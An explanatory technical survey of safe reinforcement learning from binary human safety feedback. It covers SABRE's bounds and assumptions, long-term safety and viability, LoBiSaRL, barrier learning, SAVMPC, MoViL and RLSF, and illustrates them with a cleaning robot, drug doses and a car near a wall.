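| $n_{\text{Alg}}(\epsilon, \delta)$ | Number of episodes the black-box learner needs to come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy |

The probability $\delta$ applies to reward and the number of queries, but not to safety, because every allowed policy is safe whatever labels the agent has collected. An unlucky agent may clean badly or ask too many questions, but under the assumptions it still takes no unsafe action.

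Labels and episodes grow at very different rates as the user asks for more:

| Change | Label bound | Episode bound |
|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01 | Roughly 2 times as high | At least 10 times as high |
| $H$ rises from 5 to 10 | Roughly 4 times as high | At least 16 times as high |

When $\epsilon$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, $\log(1/\epsilon)$ doubles from about 2.3 to 4.6, while $1/\epsilon$ rises from 10 to 100. The hidden logarithmic factors also depend on $\epsilon$, so the label bound more than doubles, but it grows far less than tenfold.

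The episode bound can grow faster than the table's minimum because it includes the episodes required by the black-box learner. With UCB-VI, a learner for problems with a finite number $S$ of states, SABRE needs on the order of $H^8 S^2 A/\epsilon^2$ episodes, leaving out the other factors, so making $\epsilon$ ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many episodes. This improves on the 2022 preprint by Bennett and colleagues, which had $S^4$ in place of $S^2$.

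These bounds show how the requirements grow but are of little use for planning. For the cleaning robot, $H^2$ alone is 1.44 million, before multiplying by the other factors. Having the robot choose an action every ten seconds instead of every second would cut $H^2$ to a hundredth, but the owner would then have to judge the safety of ten-second manoeuvres.

### Why labels grow so slowly

The proof tracks the average share of an episode that a policy spends in doubtful states. It first shows that, for a single policy, this share halves if the agent follows the policy and the oracle labels enough of the doubtful states the agent meets. The number of states to label depends mainly on the richness of the safety class and the disagreement coefficient. It does not depend on how rare the doubtful states have become.

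When doubtful states are ten times rarer, the agent needs about ten times as many episodes to find the same number of them. Each halving therefore takes about the same number of labels but twice as many episodes as the one before, so labels grow with $\log(1/\epsilon)$ and episodes with $1/\epsilon$.

The second step covers all the policies allowed in an epoch. In each iteration, the learner finds a policy whose share of doubt is close to the highest, and the labels halve that policy's share. Other policies pass through some of the same states, so their doubt falls too. Bennett and colleagues prove that halving the highest share of doubt among all allowed policies takes at most $8d_\Pi$ iterations. The halving repeats until the highest share reaches a target of $\epsilon/(4H^3)$.

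The third step extends the result to safe policies that the agent was not yet allowed to use. Every policy starts an episode from the same mix of states, so the first epoch removes almost all doubt about the first action. The second epoch can then explore what follows each safe first action, and so on. After $H$ epochs, there is almost no doubt about any step of any safe policy, and $U(\mathcal{D})$ is at most $\epsilon/(2H)$. By Lemma 1, the remaining doubt causes a loss of at most $\epsilon/2$. The final optimisation may add another $\epsilon/2$, for a total loss of $\epsilon$.

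### What fails without each assumption

If the policy-cover dimension or the disagreement coefficient is unbounded, SABRE may need far too much experience and feedback to learn, but the agent remains safe. If any of SABRE's other assumptions fails, the agent may do harm.

The black-box learner must use only allowed policies and must be able to optimise any reward. Trying a forbidden action even once breaks the safety guarantee. If the learner takes only allowed actions but optimises poorly, only the reward guarantee fails. For example, it may never find the route to the doorway and so leave the kitchen dirty.

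The safety class must contain the true rule. Suppose the robot's safety features record only the height of objects, so a flat cord looks the same as bare floor. Once the owner has labelled bare floor safe, every remaining rule also classifies driving over the cord as safe. To save labels, SABRE asks only when the remaining rules disagree, so it would never discover this mistake. Bennett and colleagues call the need for a correct class a major limitation. CAL's standard analysis has the same limitation. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) could not use that analysis because its sets of rules did not always contain the best one.

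Choosing a very rich class doesn't solve the problem. Some flexible classes, such as those based on the widely used Gaussian kernel, can fit any combination of labels, so the safety of an unlabeled action stays uncertain no matter how many others are labeled. Bennett and colleagues suggest assuming a minimum gap between safe and unsafe cases, but that assumption could also be wrong.

Without a fallback policy, the agent might have no allowed policy, even in its first episode. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) notes that a growing number of papers assume a safe fallback action exists, but Wachi and colleagues object that many dangerous situations have none.

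In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) don't require a known fallback and assume only that some safe policy exists. Their agent learns from numerical costs and may take unsafe actions while learning, but they limit the total amount by which its actions exceed the safety threshold. With $S$ states and $K$ episodes, that total grows roughly as $H\sqrt{SAK}$ in the worst case. A hundred times as many episodes would therefore raise the limit on the total about tenfold and cut the average per episode to about a tenth. The total grows much more slowly if every action over the threshold exceeds it by at least some fixed amount. Such a limit may be acceptable if unsafe actions only make a robot bump into furniture, but it doesn't rule out a serious accident such as a fall down the stairs.

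The policy-cover dimension $d_\Pi$ must be finite, meaning that any set of allowed policies contains $d_\Pi$ policies that together spend at least as much time in any part of the environment as any single policy in the set. In a problem with $S$ states, $S$ policies are enough, because for each state the designer can pick the policy that visits it most often. The number can stay small even when the robot's camera produces endless different images, as long as the images come from a limited number of underlying situations. If every route led to surroundings that no other route reached, labels from one route would do little to reduce uncertainty about the others, and there would be no limit on the number of iterations.

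The disagreement coefficient must also be finite. It is based on the rules that are wrong in at most a fraction $r$ of the cases the agent meets. The coefficient is the share of cases on which these rules disagree, divided by $r$, for the $r$ that makes this ratio highest. In the drug example with random doses, the cut-off rules that are wrong for at most 1 per cent of doses have limits between 64 and 66. They disagree on 2 per cent of doses, so the ratio is 2. No other $r$ gives a higher ratio, so the coefficient is also 2.

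The ratio can be much larger for isolated hazards. Suppose a drug is safe at every dose, but the safety class also allows a single narrow range of dangerous doses anywhere on the scale. A rule with a dangerous range one unit wide is wrong for only 1 per cent of doses. But the range could be anywhere, so these rules together leave every dose in doubt, and the ratio is 100. With ranges a tenth as wide it is 1,000, and it grows without limit as the ranges narrow. The learner would need labels from almost every part of the scale to rule out a dangerous range. This class has a VC dimension of only 2, so a simple class is not enough to keep the number of labels low. Bennett and colleagues give a weaker condition for some problems with an infinite coefficient, but this example fails that condition too.

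Lastly, the oracle must always be correct. SABRE permanently discards every rule that contradicts a label, so one wrong label can eliminate the true rule. If a doctor mistakenly calls a dose of 70 safe for the patient whose limit is 65, the agent will treat every dose up to 70 as safe.

Allowing for errors in the feedback can greatly increase the number of human queries needed. Chen and colleagues use noisy binary judgements and guarantee, with high probability, that every policy used in training meets its safety limits on average. The number of queries in their bound grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^8$, so reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies this factor by 100 million. Noise does not explain the whole difference from SABRE, because the problems differ in other ways too. For example, Chen and colleagues also learn the reward from human preferences.

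### A small experiment

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a simulated task with four actions and a horizon of 5. The task has 21 hidden states, which the agent observes only as noisy lists of numbers. It offers four routes:

- A high-reward route earns 2.8 in total, the most possible, but reveals the safety features slowly.
- A low-reward route costs 1 per step but reveals the safety features quickly.
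- The fallback action leads to a safe route with no reward and no way back.
- Unsafe actions lead to an unsafe route, which also costs 1 per step.

The black-box learner was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that works well in practice but lacks the theoretical guarantee that SABRE assumes. The safety class was linear and contained the true rule. SABRE ran for 7,000 episodes: 5,500 exploring safety, 1,000 learning to earn the real reward and 500 using the finished policy. The researchers repeated the experiment five times and compared SABRE with PPO alone, which ignored safety.

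PPO alone and SABRE both ended with nearly the highest possible reward, but PPO took many unsafe actions while learning and SABRE took none. SABRE asked the oracle to label roughly 0.2 per cent of the state–action pairs it encountered. The agent took 35,000 actions, so this would be about 70 labels, or about 280 if the count includes all four actions available at each step. SABRE earned less reward while it explored, because it followed the low-reward route.

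Because the task satisfied every assumption needed for safety, the absence of unsafe actions is not independent evidence for SABRE. An unsafe action would have revealed a bug in the program or a mistake in the proof. The experiment shows that linear programs can do the safety checks and that a few labels can settle many noisy observations when the class is right. It did not test whether people would give correct labels or whether a designer could find the right class for a real house.

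It also doesn't test the theorem's estimate of how much experience SABRE needs. The researchers used one iteration per epoch and recorded 100 episodes in each. For a horizon of 5 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the constants in the proof require more than 100 iterations per epoch and at least 40,000 episodes in each. SABRE did well with far less, which suggests that the bounds are very pessimistic for easy tasks.

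The paper's published 2023 version adds a comparison with the naive method, which could request labels at the same intervals as SABRE. The researchers tried several settings for both. SABRE learned the safety rule in fewer rounds of labelling. In its best setting, it reached a reward of 1.9, about two-thirds of the maximum, with around 70 queries, fewer than any other run that reached that reward. But Bennett and colleagues describe the naive method as "almost as competitive" overall, and it avoided SABRE's early losses on the low-reward route. This is a weak result for SABRE's more elaborate strategy, because the researchers designed the task so that a detour to learn about safety would be worthwhile. SABRE's clearest advantage is a proof of its performance. The paper leaves open whether the naive method could have one too, or whether it fails badly on some tasks.

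### Fewer labels and richer rules

SABRE has the oracle label every doubtful action in the recorded states, although a few well-chosen labels might determine the rest, as repeated halving did in the drug example. To reduce the number of labels, Bennett and colleagues suggest ordering the queries so that early answers make later queries unnecessary. In their experiment, they updated the region of disagreement as the labels came in instead of waiting for the whole batch.

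A harder problem is to extend SABRE to neural networks, which could learn safety rules directly from camera images. One option is to train several networks on the same labels and treat an action as doubtful when their predictions differ. Bennett and colleagues warn that the safety guarantee may then no longer hold. A few trained networks are only a small sample of the rules that fit the labels, and the networks may all make the same mistake.

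*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) presents NeuralCAL, a version of CAL for neural networks that does have a bound on the number of labels. But the bound grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$ instead of its logarithm, which removes much of the saving in labels. NeuralCAL is also designed for ordinary classification, where examples come from a fixed source and a small error rate is acceptable.

Chirra and colleagues keep four of the five requirements that Bennett and colleagues set out: a safety rule learned from feedback, binary answers, few queries and no queries while the agent is acting. They use neural networks and do not assume that the safety rule is linear or smooth. In exchange, they drop the requirement that the agent take no unsafe action during training. They also argue that asking people to label individual states is expensive, and in several of their tasks the evaluator gives a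 single label to a whole episode.

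## Actions that are safe now but leave no safe action later

SABRE's guarantee depends on a fallback policy that is safe in every state. A cleaning robot that can stand still has one. Wachi and colleagues object that many dangerous tasks have none, and give the example of a car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall. Even a Formula One driver could not avoid that crash, because an earlier action that did no harm at the time had already made it unavoidable.

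A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 27.8 metres per second. If its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs $27.8^2/(2 \times 8) \approx 48$ metres to stop. Suppose the car is 50 metres from a wall, with no room to steer round it, and the driver chooses an action every tenth of a second. Keeping the same speed for one more step harms nobody, but it leaves only about 47 metres. The car will then crash whatever the driver does. Under full braking, the crash comes almost three seconds later.

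### Long-term safety and viability

An oracle that judges only immediate harm would label that last action "safe". Wachi and colleagues therefore distinguish two requirements. Under an instantaneous constraint, the current action must be safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. *Long-term safety* extends this to the rest of the episode:

$$\Pr\big(f^*(s_h, a_h) = \text{safe for every } h = t, \dots, H\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

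The agent has to satisfy the safety constraint at every step $t$. An action that satisfies it at the current step can still lead to a state in which no available action satisfies it.

Control theorists describe the same problem in terms of *viability*. A state is viable if some policy can keep the agent safe from then on, and the *viability kernel* is the set of these states. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker version with a limited horizon and a small permitted chance of failure. It allows for random disturbances of any size, so it cannot guarantee safety forever.

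An expert who thinks ahead could label an action safe only if it leads to a viable state. That would catch the mistake at 50 metres, but the agent would still need something like a fallback, because a viable state has a safe action but the agent may not know which one it is. A car that rounds a bend onto an unfamiliar road may have several safe actions while the rules in its version space disagree about all of them. SABRE handles this with its fallback policy. Other methods use limits on how fast danger can grow, experience of damage, a simulator or recordings.

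### How small risks compound

Even when a safe action always exists, small risks add up, as they did over the cleaning robot's 1,200 steps. With an independent 0.999 chance of safety at each step, an episode of only 50 steps is safe throughout with probability

$$0.999^{50} \approx 0.951$$

About one episode in 20 then contains an unsafe action.

Dead ends lower the chance of finishing an episode safely even further, because the calculation holds only if the agent can find an action with a 0.999 chance of being safe at every step. Once the car has passed the last point where it can stop, it cannot finish the episode safely, however careful the driver is.

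### How LoBiSaRL keeps a margin for the future

Wachi and colleagues designed LoBiSaRL (Long-term Binary-feedback Safe RL) to meet the long-term requirement without relying on a policy that is safe everywhere. It uses their model of random labels, in which each action has a safety score $\langle \phi(s,a), w \rangle$ and the chance of a "safe" label, $\mu(\langle \phi(s,a), w \rangle)$, rises with that score. The designer chooses a threshold score $z$ at which this chance is just acceptable. With the common link function $\mu(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, a chance of 0.999 requires a score of about 6.9. The agent must keep the score of every action at or above $z$ until the episode ends, although it doesn't know the weights $w$.

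The agent receives a label for each action it takes. From these labels it calculates $\hat w$, the weights under which the labels would have been most probable, and then subtracts an allowance for error:

$$\ell_{\text{label}}(s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \hat w \rangle - \beta \sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top W^{-1} \phi(s,a)}, \qquad W = \sum_j \phi(s_j,a_j)\,\phi(s_j,a_j)^\top$$

The sum runs over all labelled actions. The square root is small for an action whose features resemble those of many labelled actions, and large for an unfamiliar one. With probability at least $1-\Delta$, the true score is no lower than $\ell_{\text{label}}$ if

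$$\beta = \frac{3\sigma}{\xi}\sqrt{\log\frac{3}{\Delta}}$$

Here $\sigma$ measures the noise in the labels, and $\xi$ is the smallest slope of the link function over the scores that might occur.

That slope makes the bound very loose in practice. The link function is almost flat where nearly every label is "safe", and at a score of 6.9 its slope is about 0.001. With $\Delta = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, which is large enough for the noisiest binary label, $\beta$ is more than 3,000. Even if every label were for the action in question, the agent would need over nine million labels to shrink the allowance to one point of score. A designer could choose a smaller allowance, but the proof would no longer apply.

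Until it has enough labels, the agent assumes that danger grows gradually. Similar states and actions must have similar features, a condition called *Lipschitz continuity*. The designer also supplies a conservative policy, such as driving at a low constant speed, under which the state moves at most a distance $\bar d$ in one step. If the agent's action differs from the conservative one by a distance $x$, the state may move up to $\eta x$ further.

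These limits determine how fast the score can fall. Each step costs at most $c$, even under the conservative policy, and a departure of size $x$ costs at most a further $kx$, where

$$c = \sqrt{m}\,L_\phi(1+L_\sharp)\,\bar d, \qquad k = \sqrt{m}\,L_\phi\big(2+\eta(1+L_\sharp)\big)$$

There are $m$ features. The constant $L_\phi$ limits how fast the features change, and $L_\sharp$ limits how fast the conservative action changes from one state to the next. Together with $u_1$, the score of the conservative action in the starting state, these quantities give a second lower bound on the current score. The agent uses the higher of the two bounds.

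Before acting, the agent also subtracts the most that the score could fall during the rest of the episode if it returned to the conservative policy from the next step. It may take the action only if the result is still at least $z$. When the agent has only the gradual-change bound to go on, the deductions for past and future steps always add up to the whole episode, and the test reduces to a budget:

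$$k\sum_{j=1}^{t} x_j \le u_1 - cH - z$$

Suppose the starting score is 9, the threshold is 6.9 and $c$ is 0.02. Over 50 steps the conservative policy could lose 1 point, which leaves a budget of 1.1 points for all departures from it in the episode. With a starting score of 7.5, even the conservative policy would fail the test, because its score could fall to 6.5, so there would be no budget. The budget can grow later if labels show that the true score is higher than the worst case.

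Within this budget, the agent maximises the expected reward minus $\lambda$ times a weighted sum of its departures from the conservative policy. The *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$ sets how heavily those departures are penalised. After each episode, the algorithm finds the smallest gap between the lower bound and $z$, then raises $\lambda$ if the gap is narrow or lowers it if the gap is wide. If the action with the best trade-off still fails the safety test, the agent takes the nearest action that passes. A badly chosen $\lambda$ therefore reduces reward, while safety depends on the test.

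### An error in the printed guarantee

The main theorem for LoBiSaRL contains what appears to be a slip. It gives the permitted chance of an unsafe episode as

$$\delta = 1 - (1-\mu(z))^{H-t}$$

But $\mu(z)$ is the chance of a "safe" label at the threshold, which Wachi and colleagues elsewhere set to one minus the permitted risk per step. Their proof instead uses $1-\mu(z)$ as the chance of a "safe" label. If $\mu(z)$ is 0.999, the printed formula guarantees only a $0.001^{49}$ probability that a 50-step episode is safe, which is practically zero.

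Their argument actually supports

$$\delta = 1 - \mu(z)^{H-t+1}$$

The exponent is one larger because there are $H-t+1$ actions from step $t$ to step $H$ inclusive. With this exponent, the probability for 50 steps is 0.951, as expected. The rest of the proof does not depend on the error.

Even the corrected guarantee covers only one episode. If 100 training episodes each met it exactly, the chance of at least one unsafe action among them would be over 99 per cent. A designer who wants all of training to be safe has to bring $\mu(z)$ much closer to 1, which raises the threshold $z$ and leaves the agent less budget for earning reward.

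### The grid-world test

Wachi and colleagues compared LoBiSaRL with four other agents on 100 randomly generated grids of 20 by 20 squares. Each episode lasted 50 moves, and a move went in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time. The largest rewards lay far from the start, so an agent could not do well by staying where it was. The safety model started with 10 labelled samples.

| Agent | Reward, relative to the reward-only agent | Unsafe actions |
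|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.32 | 23.2 |
| Reward only | 1.00 | 26.8 |
| Linear safety model | 0.73 | 18.3 |
| Instantaneous constraint | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| LoBiSaRL | 0.76 | 0.0 |

The agent with the instantaneous constraint checked each move but ignored where a random slip might leave it. LoBiSaRL avoided that agent's unsafe actions but earned about 12 per cent less reward. Even with no failures in 100 worlds, it could still fail in up to about 3 per cent of such worlds. The researchers also generated the safety rules from the kind of model that LoBiSaRL assumes, and they did not test SABRE.

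### Weaker assumptions than SABRE's, or different ones?

LoBiSaRL requires less of its known policy than SABRE does. This conservative policy does not have to be safe one metre from a wall, as long as it is safe from the start of the episode and the agent never strays too far from it. LoBiSaRL also works with labels that vary at random, whereas a single wrong label can make SABRE fail.

In exchange, the designer has to know much more about the task. The gradual-change bound requires limits on how fast the features, the conservative action and the state can change. If the designer sets these limits too low, the agent will exceed its budget without warning. The bound also requires $u_1$, the true safety score of the conservative action at the start. Wachi and colleagues use this number without listing it among their assumptions, although it is a value of the function the agent is supposed to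 learn.

The car at 100 km/h fits these assumptions poorly. The limit $\bar d$ must hold in every state, including those in which the car is already going fast. Even under full braking, a car at that speed moves 2.7 metres in a tenth of a second, so the agent must plan as if the conservative policy could move the car that far at every step. This uses up the budget quickly. The assumption suits a slow vehicle that reaches its commanded speed almost at once.

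*Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* describes both SABRE and LoBiSaRL as relying on a known safe policy. This is fair because an agent that has passed LoBiSaRL's test can return to the conservative policy and stay safe for the rest of the episode, to within the stated probability. LoBiSaRL's assumptions therefore differ from SABRE's rather than being simply weaker. Its guarantee is weaker than SABRE's because it makes safety probable rather than certain and sets no limit on lost reward or the number of labels.

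### Learning from damage

An agent with neither kind of known policy can find the dead ends by running into them. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, use a damage signal $d$, which is 1 if a step caused damage and 0 otherwise. For each state and action the agent stores a *barrier* value $B(s,a)$, which starts at 0. After each step from $s$ to $s'$, it applies the update

$$B_{\text{new}}(s,a) = \log(1-d) + B(s,a) + \max_{b} B(s',b)$$

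Here $b$ ranges over the actions available in $s'$. A harmless step adds $\log 1 = 0$. A damaging step adds $\log 0$, which is treated as $-\infty$ and permanently rules out the action. The last term rules out an action that leads to a state where every action is already ruled out.

In this way, the agent learns which actions are dangerous by working backwards from crashes. After the first crashes into the wall, it rules out the actions it took just before impact. In later attempts, it rules out the actions that lead to the states just before impact, and so on back to the last point at which the brakes can stop the car. The agent also ends an episode as soon as it reaches a state with no permitted action, so it can learn from a known dead end without another crash.

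Castellano and colleagues trained 1,000 such agents in a small maze where touching a wall counted as damage. The number of collisions levelled off, while agents using ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, kept hitting walls. The ordinary agents sometimes explored by acting at random, even after learning that an action was harmful.

Some damage is unavoidable with this approach, as Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*. They prove a limit on it instead. The expected number of trials needed to find every unsafe action is at most

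$$(L+1)\,\frac{SA}{\rho}\,\log(SA+1)$$

$S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero transition probability. The lag $L$ is the longest delay, in steps, before damage can show that an action was unsafe. The same formula also bounds the expected number of unsafe actions the learner tries. The proof assumes that the learner can test any action in any state it chooses, which is usually possible only in a simulator.

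A finite limit on unsafe trials can still be very high. Castellano and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot in a square room with an obstacle in the middle. They divided its positions and headings into 3,528 states and gave it 8 actions. Even with no lag and fully predictable movement, the formula gives a limit of about 289,000 unsafe trials. The robot learned its barrier over two million episodes of random movement, then learned to reach a goal. It succeeded in all 100 test runs. A standard Q-learning agent, which did not have the two million earlier episodes, succeeded in 49 runs after 20,000 episodes of training and in the same number after 50,000.

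An expert who can judge untried actions could prevent some of these crashes by labeling the actions in advance. But the update also depends on the state an action leads to, which the agent cannot observe without taking the action. The expert would therefore have to judge the later consequences as well as the immediate harm.

For continuous states, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, train a neural network to satisfy a similar rule. A network that labels every action in every state as doomed also satisfies the rule, since every action then leads to a state where all actions are labelled doomed. To prevent this, the researchers include some examples known to be safe. They tested the method on a pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal, using states close to upright as the safe examples. The agent failed less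 often during training than one using an established method, but it still learned partly from its failures.

A learned model of the environment can keep most failures out of the real world. Dyna-SAuR, an algorithm by Eisele and colleagues, starts with recorded data and a definition of failure. It trains several models to predict the next state and treats an action as uncertain when their predictions disagree too much. It then trains a safety filter to avoid both failures and uncertain actions. This training happens entirely inside the learned models, where failures are harmless. The agent then uses the filter while collecting new data in the real environment. The new data improves the models, which reduces uncertainty and lets the next filter allow more actions. SABRE expands its safe area in a similar way, but by reducing uncertainty about the safety rule rather than about how the system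 moves.

The researchers ran Dyna-SAuR ten times on each of two simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart while moving to a goal near the safety limits, and making a two-legged figure walk. Dyna-SAuR reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with the other methods tested, and no run on the cart task had more than one failure. The cart also travelled well beyond the area covered by its initial data. In the more complex walking task, the safe area was harder to expand, and performance stopped improving.

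### Checking for a way back

An agent that has an accurate simulator from the start can check for an escape route before each action. SAVMPC, the planner in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, does this by looking for a route back to the previous state. The method assumes that movement is deterministic and that the agent can never leave an unsafe state, as when a robot falls into a sinkhole, so a route back proves that the new state is safe.

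The check also rejects dead ends without any labels. An agent one metre in front of the wall at 100 km/h has no route back, so the check rejects that state. From any state the check accepts, the agent has a chain of routes back to the start, which it can follow if no further action passes. In training, the agent abandons the run and starts again after a set number of rejected actions.

SAVMPC simulates many sequences of actions and accepts a route that ends within a set distance, or tolerance, of the previous state. A smaller tolerance is more cautious but leads SAVMPC to reject more safe actions. The researchers simulated 300,000 random runs of up to 10 steps among 15 obstacles and compared SAVMPC's decisions with the true answers. With a tolerance of 0.075, it rejected 264,064 safe actions. Doubling the tolerance cut this to 27,974, most of them close to an obstacle or the outer boundary.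 SAVMPC never accepted an unsafe action at either setting, but a larger tolerance makes that mistake more likely because a state near a safe one may itself be unsafe.

They then used SAVMPC as a shield for PPO, the algorithm SABRE also used as its black-box learner. In a pole-balancing task that rewarded the agent for leaning the pole close to its limit, PPO alone broke the limit in 77.3 per cent of training episodes. With SAVMPC, it never broke the limit, and its final reward fell only from 542 to 534. In a navigation task with a sinkhole, SAVMPC reduced violations from 4.6 per cent to zero, while the reward fell from 959 to 843. A shield that consulted a true safety oracle also prevented every violation, but its reward in the navigation task was only 782. Two methods that had to learn during training which actions were reversible kept causing violations in both tasks.

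These results depend on a simulator that predicts the next state correctly, and on reversibility being a good substitute for safety. Pouring a drink and giving a patient most types of drugs are safe but irreversible, so SAVMPC would reject both. Conversely, a car may be able to drive back to its earlier position after hitting a pedestrian, so a route back would not show that the action was safe unless the simulator ended the run at the collision.

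### Learning viability from recordings

If there is no simulator and new trials are too dangerous, recorded behaviour may still show where the dead ends are. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start with the set $K_0$ of states that are not themselves violations. They then remove states round by round:

$$K_{k+1} = K_k \cap \text{Pre}(K_k)$$

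$\text{Pre}(K_k)$ contains the states from which some action is certain to lead into $K_k$. After $k$ rounds, the remaining states are those from which the agent can stay safe for at least $k$ more steps. The car one metre from the wall is removed in the first round, because it will crash within a tenth of a second whatever the driver does. The car at 47 metres is removed in the thirtieth. Under mild conditions, the sets shrink towards the viability kernel.

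Their method, MoViL, estimates these sets with neural networks trained on yes-or-no answers. In each round, a recorded step is a positive example if it caused no violation and ended in a state that was kept in the previous round. The network estimates how often the recorded behaviour produced a positive example from each state, and MoViL keeps the state if this share is at least 10 per cent. A state removed by mistake never returns, and removing it can cause MoViL to remove states that lead to it. MoViL therefore also keeps any state from which a recording continued safely for the required number of steps.

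Wang and Zhang prove that MoViL keeps only viable states in the limit if movement is deterministic and the networks' errors are small enough. For MoViL to keep a viable region as well, the recorded behaviour must have stayed within it often enough from every state. If drivers used an escape manoeuvre in only one case in 20, MoViL might discard the state as a dead end, which errs on the side of caution. If movement is partly random, MoViL can make the opposite error, because a recording of a lucky escape would count as proof that the state was viable.

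They tested the estimates on a simulated car that moved at constant speed around a circular obstacle and could only steer. MoViL's set, estimated from 200,000 recorded steps, overlapped with an independently calculated one by 99.34 per cent, measured as the states in both sets divided by the states in either. It wrongly accepted 0.42 per cent of the non-viable states and wrongly rejected 0.62 per cent of the viable ones. A competing method, FISOR, had a lower overlap of 94.48 per cent. It rejected 5.52 per cent of the viable states but accepted no non-viable ones, so its errors would be preferable where one crash is unacceptable.

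On 17 simulated robot and driving tasks, MoViL had the lowest average safety cost of the seven methods compared and stayed within the limit of 10 units per episode on every task. In the driving tasks, where collisions and leaving the road incurred costs, it averaged about 0.3 units, although the formal objective was zero. MoViL certifies an action only if two networks both estimate at least a 99 per cent chance that it leads to a viable state. If the preferred action fails certification, the agent takes whichever of ten candidates has the lowest predicted cost, even if that candidate would also fail.

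## Learning from one label for a whole stretch of behaviour

The cleaning robot's owner is unlikely to label all 1,200 actions of an episode one by one, but might watch a speeded-up recording and say whether anything dangerous happened. Chirra and colleagues built their method around this kind of answer. The oracle gives one label to a *segment*, which may be a single step, a longer stretch or a whole episode. A segment from step $i$ to step $j$ is safe only if every step in it is safe:

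$$f^*(s_t, a_t) = \text{safe for every } t = i, \dots, j$$

They chose this strict rule because they expected labels to be less consistent if people had to decide how many unsafe moments were too many.

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, make a similar case for labelling whole recordings. Marking a recording as undesirable is easier than defining a cost for each step, and many such recordings already exist, for example of vehicle accidents. *SafeMIL* treats the task as *multiple instance learning*, in which a learner receives a bag of items with a single label that is positive if at least one item is positive.

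A "safe" label on a 500-step episode means that every step was safe, but an "unsafe" label means only that at least one step was unsafe, which leaves $2^{500}-1$ possible combinations of safe and unsafe steps. Working out which steps were unsafe is the problem of *credit assignment*.

### How RLSF assigns blame

RLSF (Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback), an algorithm by Chirra and colleagues, alternates between two stages. In the first, the agent runs episodes with its current policy, and the oracle labels some of them. In the second, a neural network learns from the labels which steps are unsafe, and the agent improves its policy using the network's predictions as costs. The designer sets the limit on total cost in advance.

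Let $p(s,a)$ be the network's estimate of the chance that an action is safe in a given state. The estimated chance that a whole segment is safe is the product

$$p(\text{segment safe}) = \prod_{t=i}^{j} p(s_t, a_t)$$

Such a network is usually trained to give the observed labels the highest probability. This breaks down over long segments. A network that gives each step a 99 per cent chance of being safe gives a 500-step episode only a $0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$ chance. For an untrained network that gives every step an even chance, the episode's chance of being safe is about $3 \times 10^{-151}$. Because the network starts out nearly certain that every episode is unsafe, an "unsafe" label corrects almost nothing, while a single "safe" label produces an enormous correction. When Chirra and colleagues tried this, the corrections quickly vanished or exploded.

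RLSF therefore uses a *surrogate loss*, a substitute that is easier to minimise. For an unsafe segment, it replaces the probability that at least one step is unsafe, $1-\prod p$, with the probability that every step is unsafe, $\prod (1-p)$. In practice, RLSF copies the segment's label onto each of its steps and trains an ordinary classifier on the result. This labels every unsafe step correctly, but it also labels many safe steps as unsafe.

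The best possible estimate under this loss depends only on how often a step occurs in each kind of segment:

$$p^*(s,a) = \frac{d_{\text{safe}}(s,a)}{d_{\text{safe}}(s,a) + d_{\text{unsafe}}(s,a)}$$

RLSF classifies a step as unsafe if this value is below one half. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner labels 100 episodes and marks 40 of them unsafe because the robot ran over a cord:

| Step | Safe episodes with it | Unsafe episodes with it | $p^*$ | RLSF's verdict |
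|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the dock | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | Safe |
| Passing the kitchen doorway | 10 | 30 | 0.25 | Unsafe |
| Driving over a cord | 0 | 40 | 0 | Unsafe |

The robot learns to avoid the cord, but it also learns to avoid a harmless doorway because cords often lie beyond it. If 60 of the 100 episodes had been unsafe, even leaving the dock would have scored 0.40, and the robot would have learned not to leave it.

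Chirra and colleagues expect such mistakes to become rarer with more data or shorter segments. Shorter segments do help, but the error is certain to disappear only when each segment is a single step. More episodes of the same kind don't help, because the doorway would still appear in three unsafe episodes for every safe one. The robot would have to pass the doorway more often without hitting a cord, but it stops going there once it has learned to avoid it. Chirra and colleagues suspect this feedback loop explains why the agent became too cautious in one of their tests, when they kept only the labels from roughly the last two rounds. The opposite error gets corrected, because an agent that underestimates a danger still goes there.

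### Choosing which episodes to label

To reduce the number of labels it needs, RLSF shows the oracle only episodes with at least a set number of novel states. It converts each state into a short binary code that similar states usually share, and counts a state as novel if its code has not yet appeared in any labelled episode. As the agent runs out of new states to visit, RLSF queries the oracle less often, without needing a preset schedule.

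One comparison tested RLSF's rule for choosing episodes against four alternatives, which chose them at random or by the network's uncertainty, at either a constant or a falling rate. RLSF's rule gave the best results, using about 1,950 queries on average, while each alternative had 2,000. However, these results are averages over only three runs of each method. Each query shows the oracle one episode, which may require many labels.

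### When a policy that looks safe is safe

The costs RLSF learns are never lower than the true costs. Chirra and colleagues use this to derive a guarantee that a policy whose expected cost is within the limit under the learned costs is also within it under the true costs.

The proof assumes error-free labels, so an unsafe step never occurs in a segment labelled safe and its $p^*$ is zero. If the oracle sometimes overlooks an unsafe step, RLSF will still classify it correctly as long as most of the segments containing it are labelled unsafe. But if a rare hazard occurs in only one labelled episode and the oracle misses it, RLSF will classify it as safe.

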